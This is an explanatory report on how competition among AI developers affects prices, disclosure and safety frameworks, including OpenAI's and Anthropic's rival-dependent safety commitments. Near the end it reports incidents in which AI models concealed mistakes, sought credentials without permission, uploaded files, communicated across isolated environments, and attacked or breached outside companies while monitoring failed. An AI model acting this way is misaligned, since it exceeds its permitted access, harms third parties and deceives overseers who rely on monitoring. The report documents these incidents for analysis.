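OpenAI's accounts are less detailed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on press reports rather than a public filing. These totals also do not show whether OpenAI sold tokens for less than they cost to produce.

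### Why prices and markups moved

Competition is a likely reason for the deepest cut, which lowered the price of Luna by 80 percent. OpenAI attributes the cut to efficiency in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). A post on its developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, reports 20 percent lower serving costs and more than 15 percent better efficiency in generating tokens. If both gains apply in full, serving costs fall by about 30 percent, so OpenAI must have accepted a smaller markup unless it had other savings that it did not mention. The new price covers the reduced serving cost only if the old price was at least 3.5 times the old serving cost.

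OpenAI also made its largest price cut where open-weight models competed most closely. On July 30 it cut the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80 percent and that of the middle model by 20 percent, but left the most powerful model's price unchanged. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also describes cheaper Chinese models as putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

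Anthropic's price cut in September is weaker evidence that competition is reducing markups. The company said that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than its predecessor and, according to Tom's Hardware, that it had lowered costs for customers while preserving its margins. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol the same day at half the price of Opus 5.5, so competition may still have influenced how much of the saving Anthropic passed on.

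Some list prices are higher because the models are better. Google's smaller models now cost more per token than Gemini 3 Flash did, but they are also newer generations. A customer who needs only last year's performance can usually buy it for much less. More capable models also attract more use, so total spending can grow while prices fall, and a company whose AI bill has risen has not necessarily paid more for the same work.

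Scarce chips push AI prices up. EconoTimes reports that in November the monthly rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 10.9 percent and the rent for the older H100 rose 6.7 percent. Anthropic wrote in its filing that demand exceeded the computing power available to it, which would let it charge well above its serving costs even without a monopoly. But scarcity cannot explain the price cuts, because average AI prices fell in the same month that chip rents rose.

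The race contributes to this scarcity. Anthropic treats all its computing power as one shared pool and uses most of it for training, research and other internal work, so chips used to train the next model cannot serve current customers. Less pressure to train the next model might free some of these chips and lower prices. But the race also leads developers to order more chips and find cheaper ways to run models, which increases supply later. No published figures show which effect is larger.

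In Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, the head of the AI company Writer predicts that developers will raise prices once they go public, and the article compares them to Uber and Amazon, which first attracted customers with low prices. The timing so far does not fit this prediction, since Anthropic cut prices in September, filed for its listing in October and sold shares in November. But the listing is too recent to rule out later increases under pressure from shareholders. The article also claims that developers lose money on every complex query, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts, though some heavy users on flat subscriptions may still cost more than they pay.

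### Open models and market concentration

How concentrated the market looks depends on whether one measures text or spending. Open models processed more than half of the text on the Vercel platform in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie. Anthropic therefore processed less than half of the text, so its customers paid on average at least roughly twice as much per unit of text as other developers' customers. Because other models were easy to try on Vercel, this suggests that many customers think Anthropic's better results are worth the higher price. However, Vercel's users are mainly software developers and may not represent the whole market.

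The premium on any one model seems short-lived. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI cited by TechCentral.ie. That is less than Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months for Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so the company has to keep releasing better models to maintain its premium.

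Open-weight models limit the price of last year's capability more than the price of the newest. They also depend on developers that can afford to keep training them and choose to keep releasing them. If those developers stopped, customers would be left with the models they had already downloaded. The four-month lag behind closed models could then grow, and the leading developers could charge more.

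Cloud companies may also have power over prices. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Partner fees and marketing account for 19 cents of each dollar Anthropic receives, the difference between the 85 and 66 percent in its accounts. If cloud companies gained control over how customers reach AI models, prices could rise even with many developers in the race.

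### Whether prices could rise later

Racing has probably lowered prices so far. A given level of capability has become far cheaper, and OpenAI cut Luna's price by much more than the savings it announced. But nobody can observe the same market without a race, and some of the drop would have happened anyway as chips and software improved. Anthropic's accounts also show that customers did not receive the full benefit of lower costs.

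No leading developer has driven out its main rivals and then raised prices for customers who had nowhere else to go, so there is no example yet of survivors charging monopoly prices, as some claim they later will. Google's price increase in December comes closest, but rivals sell models at the same price or less. If customers stay with Carbon when a comparable model does the same work for less, that would be a sign of pricing power. If they move to GPT-6.1 Sol or an open model, the increase may not last.

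Large fixed computing contracts could push prices up or down. Anthropic's five biggest computing deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Weaker developers may be unable to bear costs of this size, and a newcomer would struggle to raise the money, which would leave fewer competitors to hold prices down. But a developer that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them has a strong reason to cut prices when chips are idle. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new capacity arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

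Better evidence would require each model's costs and revenue over several years. Public accounts seldom contain these figures, but competition authorities can demand them. The monopoly claim would gain support if the markup on older models rose after a rival left the market, if customers stayed despite cheaper and equally good alternatives, or if developers used an agreement to slow the race to hide an agreement on prices.

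## What developers publish and what they keep back

Secrecy is easier to document than pricing power because developers have often said what they were withholding and why. The usual point of comparison is the 2017 paper in which Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) quotes the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, who calls the Google paper a cautionary tale because nobody paid the company for the technology, although it had sought patents on parts of it.

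OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) left out the model's size and hardware, the computing power used to train it, the training method, and how OpenAI built the dataset. It cited the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

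Developers have since come to leave out such details as a normal practice. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power went into training. Rivals presumably can too, so withholding that number protects a developer less than withholding its training method.

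Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, also tightened its rules on publishing research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reprints part of the report. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, a six-month embargo could outlast the advantage a finding gives.

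DeepMind also held back research that showed Google's models performing worse than others and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Competition for customers explains hiding its own poor results more easily than hiding a rival's weaknesses. Google may have hidden the latter because it feared retaliation or wanted to keep attackers from learning about the flaws.

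Such rules can lead some researchers to leave. Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work, believes the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions (Fortune, 2026). Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose even less than Google about how they train their models, so people probably did not move there mainly to publish. But departing researchers take their knowledge with them, which makes an embargo on papers less effective.

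### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can hide its training method and still lose part of its advantage through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers the developer's model gives. The rival learns more if the answers include the reasoning behind them. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning gives the rival's model many lines to imitate.

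In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and hid that reasoning from users. OpenAI's stated reasons, which Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Monitoring a model works best if its reasoning is unrestricted, so OpenAI did not train the reasoning to follow its content rules, and then did not want users to see the unfiltered text. Users see a summary written by the model instead, according to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*.

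Willison, who builds software with language models, dislikes the decision and takes "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wants to stop others from training on the reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, gives the same interpretation and adds that OpenAI later accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to create R1. The two companies are competitors, and outsiders have little means of checking the accusation. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone who runs it can read its reasoning in full.

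Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying harder but cannot prevent it, because customers still need to see the answers. A contract can forbid customers to train competing models on those answers, but the developer must then detect and prove the copying. Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so these protections have not given closed developers a long lead, though the gap might be shorter without them.

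### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most systematic record of what AI developers disclose. A company gets one point for each of 100 items it discloses in enough detail, such as the computing power used in a model's final training run. The score measures what a company tells the public about its main model, not how good or safe the model is.

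Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the scoring works. Two researchers judge each item separately, and they agreed in 89 percent of cases in 2025. Companies can then object or provide more information, which raised the average 2025 score by almost 10 points. The three editions so far gave these results:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
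|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the increase in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. On average, each company revealed new information in its report on about 17 of the 100 items.

The 17-point drop in 2025 exaggerates how much companies changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time and averaged only 21.5. The nine companies that were scored in both years lost just five or six points on average, because IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The researchers had also made several indicators stricter. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new.

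Companies also cooperated less in 2025, when 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers wrote the missing reports for six companies, including Anthropic, and these scored about half as high as the reports companies prepared themselves. This may be partly because secretive companies are less willing to take part.

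Five large American companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

The developers' average openness score rose from 38 to 50 and then fell back to 38, so it did not fall steadily as competition among them intensified. OpenAI and Meta became much less open than they were in 2023, while Anthropic and Amazon became more open.

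Specific items that a company stopped disclosing are better evidence than the averages. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It also said much less about how it enforces its rules for users. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens but no longer gave a figure. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use, not the number of chips. Mistral, a French developer, had released the weights of an earlier model but did not release those of the model scored in 2025.

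Companies disclose least about training data and computing power. In 2025 they met 15 percent of the indicators on the properties of their data and 26 percent of those on computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each disclosed at most 3 of the 34 items on the resources used to build a model.

In October 2026, the latest edition of the Index was still the one from December 2025, so it does not cover the models of 2026. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported that edition's results in October and advised caution because the criteria had changed.

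### Companies' share of published research

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers from five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. But the papers companies still published documented their methods better than before, perhaps because much of what companies still submit is essentially academic work.

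The decline appears to have begun before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the race that followed cannot have started it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which counted papers that credit industry funding, also found a decline after 2020. It suggests this happened because companies moved to faster, cheaper ways of publishing and cut costs during the pandemic and the inflation that followed. A company may have published as much research as before while sending less of it to conferences.

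*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI by institution. Apart from Meta, DeepMind had the largest decline between 2020 and 2024, in both number of papers and percentage. Most of that period came before the Financial Times reported the embargo. The tighter rules may already have been in place for some time, or DeepMind may have published less for other reasons, such as moving researchers to product work.

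A July 2026 preprint by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues covers 317 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion each. More than half of them (166) had never led a research paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The 317 companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, or about 0.1 percent. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight of them had written five or more papers that the study counted.

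These numbers describe private companies in general more than the leading developers. Most of the 317 companies are not trying to build AGI, and Google and Meta are missing because they are publicly traded. The preprint also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their results. 许 quotes the AI researcher Nur Ahmed, who says that AI companies gain little from revealing technical advances, whereas drug companies can protect published findings with patents. This reason for secrecy would exist without a race, though close rivals make it stronger. *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026) reports that Chinese companies in the sample published more consistently than American ones.

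### Tests, incidents and other safety information

A developer can keep its training methods secret and still publish what it knows about its model's dangers. The 2025 Index scores these two kinds of disclosure separately, and the table shows the share of items each developer disclosed.

| Developer | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 60% | 80% |
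| OpenAI | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed nothing about computing power but more than the others about risks and safeguards, as one would expect if developers withhold only what would help rivals. Meta and xAI said little about either subject, so competition over capabilities cannot fully explain why they said so little about safety.

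Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only 4 tested their models' risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues explain that good capability results help sell a product, while publishing the product's risks may expose the company to lawsuits. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

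Developers publish some documents late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published the technical report and model card (which serves much the same purpose as a system card) for Gemini 2.5 long after releasing the model, and that British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4. A late report may reflect haste more than secrecy, if the company released the model before finishing the paperwork. Either way, customers start using the model without the information.

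Developers can also share safety findings privately. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit for AI safety and security. The Index cannot measure what members tell each other there, but it shows that they still withhold some information from the public. Google, for example, endorses the Forum's method for measuring training compute but declines to publish its own figure. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, although Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators.

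The industry has no common standard for disclosing incidents, so each developer decides when to report them. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Its models had concealed mistakes, sought credentials without permission, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments that OpenAI meant to keep separate. OpenAI also introduced a voluntary framework for reporting such cases. Delays matter most to people whose systems or files are involved, because they cannot protect themselves until they hear about the incident.

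Outside evaluators could learn more than the public does. Anthropic said in September that it would give them access to its internal systems comparable to that of its own risk teams, and by December OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work inside the company in some form, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. But both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators may publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Competition can therefore limit what is published about safety even when the findings themselves would not help a rival, because an evaluator's report may also reveal how the model works.

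### What developers still give away

Open-weight models are the most obvious evidence against a general move toward secrecy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on one widely used capability index were closed, but the next four were open. Baidu published the weights of another model in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

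Open weights let others use and adapt a model without showing them how to build it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for full information about training data, but Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included it. A developer that trails the leaders may gain by giving its model away, since this can attract users and push down the leaders' prices. Competition could therefore lead trailing developers to share more even as it makes the leaders more secretive.

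Companies are also publishing more safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that their work on testing models and on alignment (making models behave as intended) grew rapidly, but that they published much less on risks that appear after a model's release. Anthropic has revealed more than other developers about how people use its models, by publishing an analysis of one million conversations.

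In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*, more papers followed on November 24, including one that disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Mathematicians can check and build on these results. Publishing them also advertises the model's abilities without revealing how OpenAI trained it, so a company in a race has little reason to withhold them.

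In a more unusual disclosure, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time, according to Zvi. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better. OpenAI suggested this measure could help the industry pace its progress, but publishing it also helps rivals judge how close the race is.

### Which reasons explain which secrets

Competition is one of several reasons to withhold information, and its importance varies from item to item:

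| Withheld item | What rivals could gain | Other reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Training method and model size | A way to copy the approach | Attackers could use the details to find weaknesses |
| Training data | A guide to choosing data | Copyright lawsuits, and attackers planting harmful data |
| Raw reasoning | Material for distillation | The text may break the developer's content rules |
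| Energy and water use | A clue to the computing power used | No standard way of measuring it, and public criticism |
| Results of risk tests | Arguments for their own marketing | Lawsuits from people harmed by the model |
| Models skilled at hacking | A tool for their own security work | Criminals could misuse them |

The risk of lawsuits is a particularly plausible reason for hiding training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a detailed list of sources could help other authors sue. Training data has been among the least transparent topics in the Index since its first edition.

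The danger of misuse can explain why OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS. Rumours also circulated in November 2026 that developers were holding back discoveries in cryptography. If such discoveries exist, publishing them could expose encrypted data, so even a company without competitors would have good reason to keep them secret.

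Security probably doesn't justify all the secrecy that developers attribute to it. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index, including Anthropic and Google, describe how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think companies can reveal this much with little or no loss of security.

Developers say they withhold many technical details because of competition. Anthropic said it withheld 27 of the 100 items to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google cites both trade secrets and the danger of attacks as reasons for withholding details about computing power and model design. These statements are fairly credible, because a company that wanted to look responsible would have preferred to mention only safety.

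Comparisons between companies are less clear. IBM scored 95 in 2025, but it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and it estimates that the model it was scored on cost only about $10 million to build. It has little to lose by revealing methods that the leaders have already surpassed. Developers of the models thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it, which is consistent with competition encouraging secrecy. But Midjourney, which makes image generators and is not a leader in the race to AGI, scored only 14.

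Companies have reason to protect trade secrets even in ordinary competition, so a competitive motive for secrecy does not by itself show that the race is responsible. A race makes the timing of disclosure especially important, because a finding is worth most before rivals catch up. DeepMind's six-month embargo fits this pattern better than most of the other cases, because a lead over competitors might disappear in that time, while copyright problems and the danger of misuse usually would not. The embargo also came when investors were worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI.

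## What safety rules and release decisions show

Two leading developers have written their competitors into their own safety frameworks. These passages are fairly direct evidence that rivalry affects caution.

### Rules that mention rivals

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model whose dangerous abilities reach the level "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

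OpenAI set four conditions for making the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

The likely reasoning is that a safeguard protects people less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts to misuse a model, but those on a rival's equally capable model stop only 20 percent, attackers whom OpenAI blocks can turn to the rival. OpenAI could then let its figure drop to 50 percent without adding much risk. But that added risk is measured against a level the rival has already raised. If every developer reasons this way after each release, safeguards can weaken step by step across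 the industry, even though no single step adds much risk.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the whole framework, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model at the Critical level.

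OpenAI needed that response within a year and a half. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, because of its hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework by then, but the Astra announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal duties, also keeps the Preparedness Framework in use. The provision on rivals therefore probably still applied when OpenAI released Astra. The provision shows that OpenAI is prepared to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

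Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, was the first framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It required Anthropic to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

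Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint achieves little unless others join in. If one developer paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company's own safety rules thus follow the logic of an arms race. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed its rules because of what it expected rivals to do.

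In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons for the new version: it had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and governments had become less interested in regulating AI. It also argued that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for example, considers its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". But a company that cannot build a safeguard can still stop, as the old pledge required. Stopping looks pointless to Anthropic mainly because it expects others to carry on, so this reason for the change also depends partly on rivalry.

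Three commitments that depend on competitors replaced the general pledge. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
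| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

If the leading companies are only a few months apart and at least one is careless, neither of the first two commitments is likely to apply. Anthropic would then have no duty under them to delay, even though a race is most dangerous in this situation. In Armstrong's model, too, the leader can be careful and still win only if it is well ahead.

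Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge also allowed exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The main change in 2026 was therefore to the default level of safeguards. Anthropic now promises weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind, whereas it used to promise strong ones and could lower them if rivals were careless.

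The two researchers at first disliked the new policy, partly because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards. The researchers still fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

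The old policy may also have given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but wrote on its policy updates page that ruling this out was becoming harder (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. The timing is consistent with Anthropic avoiding an obligation that was about to apply, but also with its complaint that the old threshold was too vague to measure. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although it had concluded that the old rule did not require one.

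By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which keeps the three commitments. Anthropic has added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which it calls a clarification. It has also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. Under the revised definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster but progress stays level because other sources of progress are drying up. The two strongest commitments may therefore take effect later than a reader of version 3.0 would have expected.

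Anthropic now relies more on public goals that it does not treat as binding. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A company can evidently make progress on safety without a binding promise, but Anthropic both chose this goal and judged whether it had met it.

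### Testing times and safety grades

If the race leaves less time for safety, developers should now be releasing models sooner after finishing them. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the tests, that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new models. The Decoder also mentions reports from that month that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

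These figures measure different things. The six months included changing GPT-4's behaviour as well as testing it, while the later reports cover how long particular testers had with a model. Automation also lets developers run more tests in less time. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 update that it was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, while experts kept doing deeper checks. The reports therefore suggest that people had less time to look for problems nobody had anticipated, but they do not show how much less testing OpenAI did overall.

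Testing more often is not always better. Anthropic's policy originally required a full round of tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company extended this to six months because the shorter interval had forced its staff to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. It also disclosed that its latest round had been three days late and that the extra time had improved the results. A fair comparison of testing over the years would need data on the hours people and machines spent testing the final version of each model and the problems they found.

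The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly. A panel of independent experts assesses each company in six areas, such as its risk assessments and its plans for controlling very powerful AI. The panel uses public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The first three editions gave these overall grades to the American frontier developers:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
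|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

No company's grade fell between editions, even though the race sped up. This counts against the simplest version of the safety claim, that competition steadily weakens every precaution. But the panel and the indicators changed between editions, so a small improvement may reflect different graders or questions. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company can score badly.

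A higher grade also doesn't mean that a company's models have become safer. The models became much more capable over the same year, so the danger may have grown faster than the precautions improved. The institute that publishes the Index campaigns for stricter limits on AI, which gives it a stake in low grades, though the panel decides the grades.

### Releases under competitive pressure

Details of an individual release can show that rivalry was a factor in the decision, which averages can hide. For instance, an executive may name a competitor or pick a date to beat one. Such details seldom show that the product would have been safer without rivalry.

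Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, on February 7, 2023, one day after Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Within days, users published long conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or said it loved them. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

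Microsoft may have had earlier warnings. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that the company had tested a version of the chatbot in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that reports of strange behaviour had followed. Microsoft first disputed that the approval was missing, then confirmed it. Rivalry clearly influenced the release, and waiting would probably have helped, because the problem was easy to reproduce and Microsoft needed less than two weeks to reduce it. But the harm was mostly embarrassment, so the case is weak evidence of how companies treat more serious dangers.

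The complaint about GPT-4o was that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests. OpenAI presented the model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that the company was rethinking its approach.

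The length of the tests matters less here than whether the company set the launch date before it had the results. If it set the date first, the results will stop the launch only if they are bad enough to overturn a public plan. OpenAI's tests rated GPT-4o below the risk level at which the company's framework would have blocked release, and the model caused no known catastrophe. This doesn't show that a week of testing was enough, because a poorly tested model can also turn out to be harmless.

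OpenAI's mathematics project of September 2026 began with rumours about Anthropic, and Hindustan Times reports that people inside OpenAI celebrated the result as a victory in a commercial race. The project is a clear example of rivalry, but it is weak evidence of harm to safety because nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI skipped a test or weakened a safeguard for it. It mainly shows that a developer needs little information to react to a rival.

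The companies' plans to sell shares may have added to the pressure that summer. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Three days later it announced that it was on a path towards AI that can improve itself, and argued that the world needed a way to slow or pause development. Less than a week after that, OpenAI published a plan for an automated AI researcher and announced its own filing on the same day. Both companies therefore announced a faster route to a technology they considered dangerous while they were preparing to ask investors for money. The timing suggests that they were watching each other, but not that either would have followed a safer plan without the other.

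In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI believed was isolated from the internet. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, OpenAI had intentionally left some safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to raise the alarm. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three companies in tests it ran without the monitoring used for its public products.

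The recent incidents are strong evidence of poor safety work but only weak evidence that the race caused it. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some of the incidents, but he did not say which. Competition could explain why companies had not built better controls for internal use. But a developer may also switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do without them, which is a reasonable aim of a safety test. Neither company appears to have known of the breaches as they happened, so its managers did not knowingly accept them to stay ahead.

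### Pauses and delays in 2026

In the second half of 2026, several developers gave up time in a close race. The table lists what preceded each decision.

| Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses one type of training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August: Anthropic pauses riskier training environments for several weeks | The breaches of three companies |
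| September: OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | A security incident during training |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unsatisfactory internal tests |
| By mid-September: Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive |
| November: Anthropic postpones training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

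The first three decisions followed incidents. OpenAI's August pause applied to the training that prepares models for release, and the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. The pause did not fix everything that could go wrong, because another incident occurred on September 20, this time in a training run. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

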